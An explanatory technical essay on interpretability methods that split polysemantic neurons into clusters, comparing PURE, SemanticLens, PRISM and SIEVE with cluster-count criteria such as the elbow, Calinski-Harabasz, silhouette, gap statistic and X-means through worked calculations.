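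Neuron 1177 fits this description: its images are far apart overall, but the gain from splitting them is disappointing. In the idealized model, each additional concept moves the average distance over all pairs closer to d and lowers the two-cluster score. Plotting both quantities, as Dreyer and colleagues do, therefore helps identify these neurons, but not reliably. A neuron that detects one abstract pattern, such as radiating lines, can have similar values if CLIP responds to the different objects in its images.

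The problem also affects comparisons between networks. Dreyer and colleagues observed that splitting seemed to improve the distances less in ResNet-34 than in ResNet-101. They suggested that this might indicate less polysemanticity in ResNet-34, but left a proper comparison to future work. ResNet-34 might instead be more polysemantic. It has only a quarter as many neurons in this layer, so if it represents a similar number of concepts, each neuron may respond to more of them and therefore get a lower two-cluster score.

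Unequal concepts affect the score less. For the neuron with 60 dogs, 25 text images and 15 wheels, the factor is 0.86. The neuron would still count as clearly polysemantic but would look much like a neuron with exactly two concepts.

SemanticLens uses a different score. It divides the embeddings of a neuron's top images into two clusters, adds up the embeddings in each cluster, and measures how far apart the two sums point:

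$$\text{polysemanticity} = 1 - \cos\Big(\sum_{i\in C_1} v_i,\ \sum_{i\in C_2} v_i\Big),$$

where $v_i$ is the embedding of image i. If both clusters show the same sort of thing, the two sums point in nearly the same direction and the score is close to zero. The formula also works for more than two clusters, by averaging the similarity over all pairs of sums, but Dreyer and colleagues' SemanticLens paper uses two clusters throughout. The paper also considers measuring how much more alike the images become within each cluster after a split, which is close in spirit to PURE's score. That measure did worse in the study's comparison with human judgments.

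The SemanticLens score avoids one weakness, since variation within a concept largely averages out in the sums. It can still fall as concepts are added. Suppose that the embeddings of any two concepts have a cosine similarity of c, and the two clusters contain a and b concepts. The similarity between the two sums is then

$$\frac{c\,\sqrt{ab}}{\sqrt{\big(1+(a-1)c\big)\big(1+(b-1)c\big)}} .$$

If c is zero, the score is 1 for two or more concepts. If c is positive, the score falls as more concepts enter each cluster, because each sum moves toward what all the concepts have in common and the two sums become more alike. Positive similarities are more realistic. Bağcı and colleagues measured an average similarity of about 0.60 between the top 30 images of a neuron in DINOv2, using CLIP embeddings.

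For c = 0.5, the calculations give these results, with the most even grouping in every row:

| Concepts | Between-concept variance removed | PURE's score, as a multiple of (d − s) | SemanticLens score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 33% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 25% | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Using as many clusters as there are concepts would stop the SemanticLens score from falling. The score would equal 1 − c, or 0.50, in every row, so it could not be used to distinguish a neuron with two concepts from one with five. Calculating the score would also require knowing the number of concepts.

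Bağcı and colleagues were still using the two-cluster version in 2026. They calculated it from each neuron's top 30 images and reported an average of 23 percent for the original DINOv2 neurons and 15 percent for DUNE's subunits, where lower is better. This suggests that the subunits are more coherent, but the score can get worse even when a split helps. In the example above, splitting a neuron with four concepts into two subunits with two concepts each raises the score from 0.33 to 0.50, although each subunit is easier to understand than the original neuron.

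Bağcı and colleagues also report what the SemanticLens paper calls *clarity*, the average similarity between all pairs of a neuron's top images. Clarity involves no clustering, and in the idealized case it falls steadily as concepts are added, so it would correctly record the same split as an improvement. DUNE's subunits scored 68 percent on clarity, compared with 60 percent for the original neurons, which makes the claim of greater coherence more convincing than the polysemanticity score alone does. However, the SemanticLens paper acknowledges that clarity is also low for a single abstract concept whose examples look unrelated at first glance.

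### Would a larger fixed number help?

When two clusters are too few for some neurons, the simplest response is to use more for every neuron. Dreyer and colleagues tried K from two to five. As K increased, images within a cluster generally became more similar, as measured by CLIP, but the distance between clusters often decreased. They interpreted this as a sign that most of the neurons were rather monosemantic.

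The first result is weak evidence for a larger K, since adding clusters tends to make them tighter anyway. The second is more informative. In the idealized model, the average distance between images in different clusters stays at d until K reaches the number of concepts. Beyond that, images of the same concept are split across clusters, and pairs of these images lower the average. For a neuron with two equal concepts, moving from two clusters to three lowers the average from d to 0.8 d + 0.2 s, and moving to four lowers it to about 0.67 d + 0.33 s. If most neurons in a layer have one or two concepts, the layer average should fall in the same way.

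However, the decrease does not show that two clusters were enough. When some concepts are more alike than others, k-means may first separate the most different ones. If a neuron responded to dogs, wolves and cars, the average distance between clusters would fall when a third cluster separated the dogs from the wolves, even though three is the correct number. The trend is also an average over a whole layer, so a few dozen neurons like 1177 could benefit from a third cluster without changing it.

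Using too many clusters also causes problems. Splitting one concept's images between two virtual neurons creates a distinction that may not exist in the original neuron, and sorts new images between them by lighting, background or activation strength. Someone who wants to switch off the response to dogs would have to find and suppress every virtual neuron for dogs. Each cluster also has fewer images, which makes its centroid less reliable. A reference set of 100 images gives an average of 50 per cluster when K = 2, but only 20 when K = 5.

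The correct K is necessary to separate the concepts, but it may not be sufficient. Suppose that a reference set contains 90 dogs, five text images and five wheels. With K = 2, k-means merges text and wheels. With K = 3, the correct number, it can either separate them or keep them merged and divide the dogs. Separating them lowers J by 2.5 d². If the dogs follow a bell-shaped distribution along some direction, with standard deviation σ, dividing them down the middle lowers J by about 57σ². The split that minimizes J therefore divides the dogs once σ exceeds about a fifth of the distance between concepts, which could easily happen if the photographs range from close-ups to dogs in the distance.

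### Five clusters and a check on the labels

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, use five clusters (K = 5) for every neuron and then check whether the clusters differ. PRISM, which works on language models, collects 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1 percent of a neuron's activations, embeds each excerpt with a separate model, and clusters the embeddings with k-means. A large language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then receives the 20 strongest excerpts in each cluster, with the most active words marked, and writes a short description of what they have in common.

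PRISM then embeds the five descriptions and calculates the average cosine similarity over the ten pairs. A low average suggests a polysemantic neuron and a high one a monosemantic neuron. Kopf and colleagues accept that k-means will over-split a monosemantic neuron into five clusters, but they expect the clusters to get similar descriptions, which will show that there was only one concept.

One of their examples is almost exactly like this. The descriptions of nearly all five clusters of one neuron mentioned units of time, and a team member who had not seen the descriptions labeled the clusters as time measurements. The embeddings represent whole excerpts, which can be 512 tokens long, so k-means may have divided the excerpts by subject while the neuron responded to the same thing in all of them. Someone who used K = 5 and didn't compare the labels could easily have reported five concepts.

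A single description can also miss some of a neuron's concepts. An earlier project had listed a neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's descriptions for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles ("a" and "an"). This looks like good evidence for several concepts, although quantities and articles could arguably be counted together, since "a" and "three" both indicate how many of something there are.

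The argument for over-splitting holds up fairly well in an idealized calculation where clusters from the same concept get identical descriptions. With five clusters, all ten pairs of descriptions match if the neuron has one concept, six or four match if it has two (depending on how k-means distributes the clusters), three or two if it has three, one if it has four, and none if it has five. As long as descriptions of different concepts are about equally similar to one another, the average similarity falls with each added concept, up to five. This is an advantage over the two-cluster scores, which can change in the wrong direction from the third concept onward. A reader can also merge two clusters that have the same description, but if a cluster of text and wheels is labeled only "text", the reader has to go back to the images to find the wheels.

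The average still does not give the number of concepts, because two very different concepts can produce the same average as five moderately related ones. Counting concepts would require a threshold for how similar two descriptions must be to count as one concept, and that threshold would largely replace K as the arbitrary choice. It would also raise again the question of whether the cutlery neuron has three concepts or one. For neurons with more than five concepts, PRISM has the same problem as PURE, because some clusters must contain more than one concept. With eight equal concepts, five clusters remove only four sevenths of the between-concept variance.

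Everything also depends on the descriptions being good. To test theirs, Kopf and colleagues had Gemini write ten new texts that fit each description, then checked whether these activated the neuron more strongly than ordinary texts did. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen generated text activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance. Across 60 neurons from three layers of GPT-2 XL, the best of a neuron's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, and the average over all five was 0.65. An earlier method that writes one description per neuron scored 0.64.

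Comparing 0.85 with 0.64 overstates PRISM's advantage, because the best of five attempts will usually beat a single attempt. When Kopf and colleagues gave neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons as a control, the best of five still scored 0.65, while the average was 0.52. The real descriptions score clearly higher, so at least one of the five clusters usually captures something the neuron responds to. But PRISM's average description predicts the neuron no better than the single description from the earlier method. Some of the five probably describe incidental features of the texts, as one would expect if K is too large for many neurons or if the clusters are mixed.

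In a second control, Kopf and colleagues replaced the excerpts with random sentences, assigned them to clusters at random, and asked Gemini for descriptions as before. The descriptions scored 0.54 on average, close to chance. Gemini still described these clusters even though they had no common theme, so a plausible description is not evidence that a cluster contains one concept.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the other language model they studied, show a weakness in treating dissimilar descriptions as a sign of polysemanticity. The five descriptions of a Llama neuron were often nearly as dissimilar as five descriptions drawn at random from other neurons. Kopf and colleagues suggest that Llama's descriptions are more diverse, which would make its neurons look highly polysemantic. However, the average description of a Llama neuron scored only 0.52, so most of them predicted its activation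 hardly better than chance. Descriptions that have little to do with a neuron would also differ from one another, so a monosemantic neuron with five bad descriptions would look polysemantic. The low similarity among Llama's descriptions may therefore be at least partly due to failed descriptions.

The comparison with human judgment is encouraging but very small. One PRISM author labeled the clusters of six neurons and rated how polysemantic each neuron seemed, and the ratings correlated highly with PRISM's scores. For one neuron, the person and Gemini agreed that it was polysemantic but only partly agreed on its concepts. Both mentioned special occasions and US presidents, but the person also used the labels "separation" and "encryption", where Gemini had written about recollection and personal experiences.

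Kopf and colleagues chose five clusters as a compromise between covering a neuron's concepts and keeping the result readable. They leave methods that could arrange the descriptions in a hierarchy to future work. They also leave the effect of changing the number of clusters to future work, partly because processing one neuron, including generating its five descriptions, takes about nine minutes on a high-end GPU. They say that the expense of commercial language models also limited how many settings they could test.

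In *SPICE*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues criticize fixed values of K in general as a manual heuristic that makes methods less general and harder to scale. Examples from Bağcı and colleagues' paper support this criticism. In one layer of DINOv2, their method leaves one neuron whole and divides others into two to eight subunits. These counts depend on the method's settings, but if even half of them are roughly right, two clusters would mix concepts in many of these neurons, while five would split the simplest neuron unnecessarily and still be too few for the most complicated one.

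## Can a score computed for each candidate number choose it?

Any fixed K will be wrong for some neurons in a layer, so an alternative is to choose K separately for each neuron. A researcher clusters the neuron's reference set with K = 2, 3, 4 and so on, scores each result, and keeps the K with the best score. The k-means objective J can't be that score because it keeps falling as K grows. The usual methods therefore measure how quickly J falls, or compare distances within clusters to distances between them.

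### The elbow

The *elbow method* plots J against K and looks for the point where the curve stops falling steeply. Each new cluster lowers J a lot while it separates real groups, and much less once it only divides points that belong together. For the earlier example of six points at 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21, J falls from 401.5 at K = 1 to 101.5 at K = 2 and 1.5 at K = 3, but only to 1 at K = 4, so the curve has a clear bend at K = 3.

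Reference sets are rarely this clear. For the neuron with 60 images of dogs, 25 of text and 15 of wheels, if the concept centers are all a distance D apart, adding a second cluster lowers J by 18.4 D² and adding a third lowers it by another 9.4 D². Each further cluster lowers J only by what k-means gains from dividing a single concept. People could disagree about whether the bend is at two clusters or three.

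Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, argues that researchers should abandon the method. His main objection is that the curve has much the same shape whether or not the data contain clusters. If points are spread evenly along a line, for example, cutting the line into K equal pieces reduces J to 1/K² of its original value, which gives 100, 25, 11, 6 and 4 percent for K from 1 to 5. The curve drops steeply and then flattens, so a viewer could easily see an elbow at two or three, although the points form no groups.

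The position of the bend also depends on how someone draws the plot. The two axes measure different things, so the angle between two parts of the curve has no meaning, and stretching an axis can move the apparent elbow. Several formulas locate the elbow without relying on a viewer's judgment, but many of them depend on the largest K in the plot. Schubert tested a number of them on an artificial data set with 25 clusters. Their answers ranged from 3 to 38, and none was 25. One popular formula, Kneedle, chose eight clusters when the plot ended at K = 50 and ten when it ended at K = 100. The 1953 article usually credited with the method had already expressed doubts about how much the curves could show.

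### The Caliński–Harabasz index

Calinski and Harabasz proposed a score in 1974 that corrects for the number of clusters. If $J_K$ is the value of J with K clusters and n is the number of images, the index is

$$\mathrm{CH}(K) = \frac{(J_1 - J_K)/(K-1)}{J_K/(n-K)} .$$

The numerator is the variation that the clusters account for, $J_1 - J_K$, divided by K − 1. The denominator is the variation left inside the clusters, divided by n − K. Adding a cluster always increases $J_1 - J_K$, but the index rises only if that gain outweighs the larger divisor. For the six points, the index is about 12 for K = 2, 400 for K = 3, 267 for K = 4 and 201 for K = 5. The highest value is at K = 3, which groups the points into the three pairs.

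The Calinski-Harabasz index has the same form as the F-statistic, which statisticians use to test whether several groups have different means. Schubert points out that this test isn't valid here, because k-means has already formed the groups to make their means as different as possible. A high value therefore doesn't show that the clusters are real, and Calinski and Harabasz called the index only an "informal indicator" of the best number of clusters.

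In Schubert's tests, the index found all 25 clusters in the set where the elbow formulas failed. On evenly spread data with no clusters, it chose 9 clusters when he allowed up to 10, and 20 when he allowed up to 25. He notes that a person looking at the scores could still recognize these results as poor, but an automatic search over thousands of neurons would choose the number with the highest score.

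### The silhouette

The score that has caught on most in work on neurons is the *silhouette*, which Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, introduced as a way of drawing clusters. It gives every image its own value. For image i, let a(i) be the average distance to the other images in its cluster. Then compute the average distance from i to the images in each of the other clusters, and let b(i) be the smallest of these averages. The silhouette of the image is

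$$\mathrm{sil}(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}} .$$

A value near 1 means the image is much closer to its own cluster than to any other. A value near 0 means it lies between two clusters, and a negative value means it is closer on average to another cluster than to its own. An image alone in its cluster gets 0 by convention. The score for a given K is the average over all images, and the search keeps the K with the highest average.

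Rousseeuw expected this average to peak at the natural number of clusters. If K is too low, some clusters contain several groups, which raises a(i). If K is too high, the algorithm has to split a group into neighboring clusters, which lowers b(i). Both changes shrink the silhouettes.

One of his examples used political science students' ratings of how different twelve countries were from one another. The average silhouette was 0.28 for two clusters and 0.33 for three, the highest value for any K. The three clusters were roughly the Western countries, the developing countries and the Communist countries. With two clusters, India was placed with the Communist countries, but its silhouette of −0.04 showed that it fitted the other cluster about as well. The individual values can therefore show which images fit poorly in their assigned cluster, even when the average looks acceptable.

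The silhouette depends only on the distances and the cluster assignments, so it works with any clustering algorithm. *Clustering with the Average Silhouette Width* (Batool and Hennig, 2019) proposes algorithms that search directly for the clusters with the highest average silhouette.

### Three unrelated concepts

The idealized neurons from the previous section show when this search should succeed. Suppose a neuron responds to three equally common concepts, with a distance s between any two images of the same concept and a larger distance d between any two images of different concepts.

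With K = 3, every image has a(i) = s and b(i) = d, so the average silhouette is 1 − s/d. With K = 2, one concept has a cluster to itself and its images still score 1 − s/d. The other two concepts share a cluster. Half of the images around each of theirs belong to the other concept, so a(i) rises to (s + d)/2 and the silhouette falls to half of 1 − s/d. The average over all images is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\Big(1-\tfrac{s}{d}\Big) + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1-\tfrac{s}{d}\Big) = \tfrac{2}{3}\Big(1-\tfrac{s}{d}\Big).$$

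The search therefore selects three clusters, whatever the values of s and d. With K = 4, k-means must split one concept. Images in the two pieces have a(i) = b(i) = s and score zero, so the average drops back to two thirds of its peak.

The same reasoning works for m unrelated concepts. For K up to m, the average is (K/m)(1 − s/d) however k-means groups the concepts, so it rises with each additional cluster until every concept has its own. Searching over K is therefore a clear improvement over the two-cluster scores that Dreyer and colleagues and others use. Those scores can only show that a third concept has made the clusters worse, while the search can add a third cluster, which raises the score again.

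### Two related concepts and an unrelated one

Suppose the neuron responds to dogs, wolves and cars, again equally often. Images of dogs are 0.7 from images of wolves, both are 1 from images of cars, and two images of the same concept are 0.4 apart. With K = 2, k-means puts the dogs and wolves together.

| | K = 3 | K = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.429 | 0.450 |
| Wolves | 0.429 | 0.450 |
| Cars | 0.600 | 0.600 |
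| Average | 0.486 | 0.500 |

The search chooses two clusters, although every dog is much closer to the other dogs than to any wolf. Merging dogs and wolves raises a(i) for a dog from 0.4 to 0.55, which lowers its silhouette. But the merge also removes the wolves as the nearest other cluster, so b(i) rises from 0.7 to 1, which raises the silhouette by slightly more. Because the silhouette compares each image only with its nearest other cluster, the score falls when two clusters are near each other, even if they are clearly separated.

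With these distances, the silhouette merges dogs and wolves whenever they are less than about 0.72 apart. For this neuron, the Caliński–Harabasz index is about a tenth higher for three clusters than for two, so it keeps them separate. It merges related concepts only when they are less than about 0.66 apart. Schubert's results show a similar difference. On the data set with 25 clusters, the silhouette selected 21 because it left touching clusters joined.

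Whether the merger is a mistake depends on what K is supposed to count, but reporting only K = 2 would hide how close the result was. Schubert found that eight clusters gave an informative description of his data set's coarse structure, and 25 gave one of its finest divisions. Publishing the score for every K lets readers see such alternatives.

### Why near-ties are common in embeddings

In these examples, images of different concepts were up to two and a half times as far apart as images of the same concept. Embeddings and activation vectors often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. With that many, the two distances can be much more similar, because a squared distance adds up the differences on every axis, including all the ways two pictures of a dog can differ.

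Suppose each image is a vector of 500 numbers, two images of the same concept typically differ by 1 on each axis, and the centers of any two concepts are 10 apart. Two images of the same concept are then s = √500, or 22.4, apart, and two images of different concepts are d = √(500 + 100), or 24.5, apart, which is only about 10 percent more. The concepts still don't overlap, because the distance between two centers is about 14 times the standard deviation of either concept along the line joining them. Yet for a neuron with three such concepts, the average silhouette is 0.087 for K = 3 and 0.058 for K = 2. The correct K still has the higher score, but by only 0.03, compared with 0.2 when s = 0.4 and d = 1. The Caliński–Harabasz index is also only about 7 percent higher for three clusters than for two.

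A large reference set partly averages out random differences between images, but not systematic ones. If some of the images were taken outdoors, or show animals of the same breed, the extra similarity among them can easily exceed 0.03.

Related concepts also become easier to merge. Suppose that the embeddings have length one, with a cosine similarity of 0.7 between images of the same concept and 0.5 between images of unrelated concepts. The corresponding distances are 0.775 and 1. Choosing the number of clusters by silhouette then merges two concepts if the similarity between their images is above about 0.58. This threshold is closer to 0.5 than to 0.7, so two concepts that have little in common could end up in one cluster.

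In the limiting case Rousseeuw discusses, all distances are equal and every silhouette is zero for every K. He advises that when even the best average is small, it may be better to look for an alternative to clustering. But clear groups can also produce a small average when the embedding has many irrelevant axes, as the 500-number example shows. Contribution vectors should help, because they contain zeros for the lower neurons that don't affect the studied neuron.

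A very high silhouette can also accompany the wrong number of clusters. In the earlier example of dogs and signs by the sea and on grass, the activation vectors formed four points, while the contribution vectors formed two. If the reference set held several images of each kind, the search would choose four clusters from the activations and two from the contributions. Both results would get a perfect average of 1, so the score can't be used to tell which vectors were appropriate. Schubert more generally advises researchers to pay attention to how they prepare their data, since no choice of K can make up for bad preparation.

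### Rare concepts and the average

The usual average silhouette counts every image equally, so merging or separating rare concepts barely changes it. For the neuron with 60 dog images, 25 text images and 15 wheel images, with equal distances between the concepts, the average at K = 3 is again 1 − s/d. At K = 2, text and wheels share a cluster and the average is 0.81 times that value, compared with 0.67 times for three equally common concepts. With 90 dog images, five text images and five wheel images, the factor is 0.95, so separating the two rare concepts improves the score by only about 5 percent.

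That improvement appears only if the clustering algorithm finds the right groups, because the score can only be used to compare clusterings that the algorithm produces. As the previous section showed, k-means with K = 3 may divide the 90 dogs in two and leave text and wheels together. Most images then lie close to both dog clusters and have low silhouettes, so the search goes back to K = 2.

Unequal sizes also make the silhouette more likely to be higher when related concepts are merged. If dogs and wolves are 0.75 apart and the other distances are as before, the silhouette is higher with them separate when they are equally common, but higher with them merged when there are four times as many dogs as wolves. Most of the points around a dog in the merged cluster are other dogs, so the few wolves lower its score only slightly.

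Some researchers average the silhouettes within each cluster and then average the clusters, which gives a small cluster as much weight as a large one. For the neuron with 90 dogs, this lowers the factor for K = 2 from 0.95 to 0.75, so the rare concepts count for more. But it also raises the score for merging equally common dogs and wolves. At the original distance of 0.7, the scores are 0.486 for three clusters and 0.525 for two, because the well-separated cars now make up half of the two-cluster average instead of a third. Anyone who reports a silhouette should therefore specify which average they used.

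A single outlying image can also make the average silhouette misleadingly high. Rousseeuw gives the example of seven identical points and one point far away. Splitting them into two clusters gives an average of 0.88, even though one cluster contains only the outlier. With 99 identical images and one outlier, the average would be 0.99. He recommends looking at the individual silhouettes before accepting a high average, and perhaps setting the outlier aside and clustering again.

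### How SIEVE uses the silhouette

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, included a silhouette search in SIEVE, their complete method for describing neurons. They applied SIEVE to the second-to-last layer of three image classifiers: the convolutional networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and the transformer ViT-B/16.

SIEVE first selects neurons that respond much more strongly to a few images than to most. It runs a large set of images through the network and keeps a neuron only if its 99th-percentile activation is at least about ten times its median activation. For each neuron it keeps, SIEVE collects the 20 images with the highest activations and crops each one to the region that activated the neuron most.

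SIEVE then computes a feature vector for each crop and groups the vectors by agglomerative hierarchical clustering, using the silhouette to choose the number of clusters. CLIP compares the crops in each cluster with a list of possible labels, and the two labels with the highest average similarity become the hypotheses for that cluster. Ji and colleagues use "K = 2" for this number of labels per cluster, not for the number of clusters. They don't give a range for the number of clusters.

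In its last step, SIEVE tests each label on new pictures made by an image generator. It measures the *activation rate*, the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99 percent of the original images do. For neuron 162 of ResNet-18, the activation rate was 0.98 for pictures of a "curly dense coat" but only 0.26 for pictures of "small round beards". Ji and colleagues take the low rate as a sign that the second label is wrong. That doesn't mean the neuron had one cluster too many, since a single cluster can produce both a good label and a bad one.

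On ResNet-50, SIEVE's labels had an average activation rate of 86.3 percent, compared with 57.9 percent for the best earlier method, CLIP-Dissect. This is the basis for Ji and colleagues' claim of an improvement of about 1.5 times, but the comparison flatters SIEVE. It discards every hypothesis with a below-average activation rate and then calculates the average again from the rest, which would raise the score of almost any method. They also report what happens when they leave out parts of the procedure:

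| Version of SIEVE | Average activation rate |
|---|---|
| Without selection, clustering or verification | 45.6% |
| Without verification | 72.9% |
| Without selection | 77.9% |
| Without clustering | 81.5% |
| Complete | 86.3% |

The version without verification is a fairer comparison with CLIP-Dissect. It still does considerably better, although part of its lead may come from leaving out neurons with scattered responses. Changing the selection threshold from ten to other values between four and twelve barely affected the complete method, whose activation rate stayed between 85.6 and 86.3 percent.

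Clustering adds about five percentage points. Without it, all 20 crops share the same hypotheses, so the comparison is effectively between choosing K by silhouette and setting K = 1 for every neuron. The improvement is decent evidence that dividing the crops helps, but Ji and colleagues didn't compare the silhouette with a fixed K of two or five, or with another score, so there is no evidence here that it finds the right number.

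Verification does not show whether K is right, because it can reject a wrong label but can't reveal a missing concept. If a cluster contained text and wheels but was labeled "text", generated pictures of text would activate the neuron, and the label would pass. A neuron divided into too many clusters would probably also do well, because two clusters of dog faces could both receive correct labels, or one could receive a spurious label that verification then removes. The average activation rate can therefore be high when K is too low or too high.

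The small reference set makes the choice of K more fragile. In the example with dogs, wolves and cars, the averages for two and three clusters differed by 0.014. With 20 crops, a change of 0.29 in one crop's silhouette could reverse the choice. A concept that accounts for 5 percent of the neuron's strongest responses would have only one crop on average, and a cluster containing only that crop would have a silhouette of zero. SIEVE's search is therefore better suited to finding a neuron's main concepts than to counting all of them.

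The activation rate stayed high for a ResNet-18 trained to recognize places, at 84 to 86 percent depending on the list of labels, but fell to 75.5 percent for one trained on satellite images. CLIP-Dissect reached only 43.2 percent on the satellite version. Ji and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference between real aerial views and the generator's pictures, so a low activation rate may reflect the generator as much as the label.

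### Why the search starts at two

The silhouette has no value for K = 1, because b(i) is the distance to another cluster and there isn't one. Rousseeuw assumes throughout that K is greater than one. A script for the R Project's clustering software leaves the value for one cluster missing and starts the search at two. The Caliński–Harabasz index is also undefined for one cluster, since its formula would divide zero by zero.

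A search that keeps the highest silhouette will therefore find at least two clusters in every neuron. In Schubert's tests, the silhouette was highest at three clusters for a single bell-shaped cloud of points and at four for evenly spread points. Raising the maximum K changed neither result.

Rejecting low scores won't reliably solve the problem. Suppose a neuron responds only to dogs, photographed against two kinds of background, and two dogs with similar backgrounds are 10 percent closer together than two with different backgrounds. Splitting the images by background then gives an average silhouette of 0.10. The three distinct concepts in the 500-number example scored only 0.087 with the correct K, so any threshold that accepted them would also accept the two backgrounds. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* likewise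 uses silhouettes only to compare K from two to five, and requires a separate test that allows K = 1 to call a neuron monosemantic.

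## How can one tell whether a neuron has more than one concept at all?

A neuron with one concept should have K = 1, but k-means with K = 2 will still split its images, and the split will look like an improvement. When Dreyer and colleagues divided the CLIP embeddings of ResNet-50 neurons in two, the images within a cluster became more alike for most neurons. But k-means had formed the clusters from those same embeddings, so almost any set of images would give this result. Even splitting a single bell-shaped distribution down the middle reduces the variance within each half by 64 percent.

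A useful test compares the improvement from splitting a neuron's reference set with the improvement from splitting data that has only one group. Statisticians have proposed several such tests, but they mostly tried them on data with few dimensions or many points. A neuron's reference set typically has only 100 images, each represented by hundreds or thousands of numbers.

### Comparing with a cloud that has no clusters

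Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed the *gap statistic*, which makes this comparison directly. The researcher generates B artificial data sets, each with as many points as the real one, spread evenly over a box that covers the range of the real data. K-means then clusters both the real and the artificial points for K = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If $J^*_{K,b}$ is the k-means objective for artificial set b, the gap is

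$$\mathrm{Gap}(K) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log J^*_{K,b} - \log J_K .$$

The method selects the smallest K for which

$$\mathrm{Gap}(K) \ge \mathrm{Gap}(K+1) - s_{K+1}, \qquad s_K = \mathrm{sd}_K\sqrt{1+1/B},$$

where $\mathrm{sd}_K$ is the standard deviation of $\log J^*_{K,b}$ over the artificial sets. The rule gives K = 1 if cutting the real data in two lowers log J by no more than cutting the artificial data does, apart from the allowance $s_2$ for simulation error.

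Tibshirani and Walther (2005), in *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*, compared the gap statistic with other methods on simulated data. They used two kinds of box, one aligned with the original axes and one aligned with the directions in which the data vary most. The table gives the number of correct answers in 50 trials:

| Simulated data | Gap, original axes | Gap, rotated box | Caliński–Harabasz |
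|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster, 200 points in 10 dimensions | 49 | 50 | 0 |
| Two long clusters in 3 dimensions | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Four overlapping clusters in 2 dimensions | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Three clusters, 99 points in 1,000 dimensions | 8 | not tested | 0 |

The first row shows the gap statistic's main advantage, but the single cluster in that test was an evenly filled box, just like the artificial data. A neuron's images are unlikely to fill a box evenly. Photographs of dogs may differ mostly in how close the camera was, which gives a long cloud, and cutting a long cloud in half lowers J more than cutting an even box does. The second row suggests that this can lead to too many clusters. The gap statistic cut the two long clusters into three to seven pieces when the box was aligned with the original axes, and rotating the box prevented this.

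Tibshirani and Walther left the rotated box out of the 1,000-dimensional test because they thought it was unclear how to apply it when there are more dimensions than points, as is usual for neurons. With a box aligned to the original axes, the gap statistic gave a single cluster in 30 of the 50 trials. They don't explain this surprising result. Going from one cluster to two should have lowered J by about 16 percent in these data, compared with one or two percent for an evenly filled box, so the way they ran the test may be the cause. But *On perfect clustering of high dimension, low sample size data* (2016) also reports poor results for the gap statistic in four of six simulated examples.

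The gap statistic can also fail in the opposite direction. *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function* (Mohajer, Englmeier and Schmid, 2011) simulated 50 widely scattered points and 50 nearly identical ones in 100 dimensions. On average, the gap kept rising with K, so the stopping rule had no K at which to stop. In many dimensions, all the scattered points are about equally far apart, so each further cluster lowers J by about the same amount in the real and the artificial data. The gap is the logarithm of the artificial data's J divided by the real data's J, and this ratio rises when both fall by the same amount. For example, if J falls from 100 to 99 to 98 in the artificial data and from 60 to 59 to 58 in the real data, the ratio rises from 1.667 to 1.678 to 1.690. Neuron 143 might produce this pattern, because its images include many similar custard apples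 and a varied set of other things.

Mohajer and colleagues suggest leaving out the logarithm, which fixes this case but makes the method worse at finding overlapping or rare clusters. Even with the logarithm, the gap statistic misses rare clusters. For two round clusters in two dimensions, with centers five standard deviations apart, it gave K = 1 once one cluster was about six times as large as the other. It could easily miss a concept that accounts for 10 of 100 images.

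Saying only that one used the gap statistic also leaves unclear whether distances were squared and which stopping rule was applied. The default version in R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters* uses unsquared distances and a slightly different stopping rule from the original. For one set of example values there, the available stopping rules give three, five or six clusters.

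Clusters can be found even when the distances within and between them differ only slightly. In *A Graph-based Approach to Estimating the Number of Clusters*, Bai and Chu (2024) simulated three clusters of 100 points and increased the number of dimensions while keeping the centers equally far apart. From 50 dimensions on, the distances within and between clusters looked almost identical and scores based on J were less useful, but clustering with K = 3 still put more than 95 percent of the points in the right groups.

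### Splitting a cluster only when the data justify it

Another approach starts with one cluster and asks repeatedly whether to divide it. Pelleg and Moore (2000), in *X-Means*, make this decision with the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters. For n points in p dimensions,

$$\mathrm{BIC} = L - \frac{K(p+1)}{2}\log n ,$$

where L is the log-likelihood, a measure of how well K round, bell-shaped clusters fit the data. X-means keeps a split if the BIC of the two new clusters is higher than that of the old one.

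With 100 images in 2,048 dimensions, the second cluster adds 2,049 parameters, which seems a prohibitive cost. But every image also contributes 2,048 numbers to the likelihood, and the two effects nearly cancel. Leaving out a small term for the sizes of the clusters, X-means accepts a split if

$$\log\frac{J_1}{J_2} > \frac{\log n}{n},$$

which means that J has to fall by about 4.5 percent. Splitting a round cloud of 100 points in 2,048 dimensions lowers J by at most about 1.5 percent, so X-means correctly leaves it whole. The three concepts in the earlier 500-number example would pass, since the first split lowers J by about 6 percent. But a single concept would pass too if its images vary mostly in one direction. Cutting through the middle of that direction is enough once it accounts for about 7 percent of the total variance, and differences in lighting or camera distance could easily do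 that.

Bies, Dabbs and Zou (2009), in *On Determining The Number Of Clusters*, tested X-means on round clusters in up to 30 dimensions. It nearly always found the right number, but in rare cases it produced far too many. In one set of 50 trials, it found the correct 20 clusters 49 times and 447 clusters once. Hamerly and Elkan, in *Learning the k in k-means*, tested it on stretched clusters. When there were five in 32 dimensions, X-means always chose 20, the highest number they allowed.

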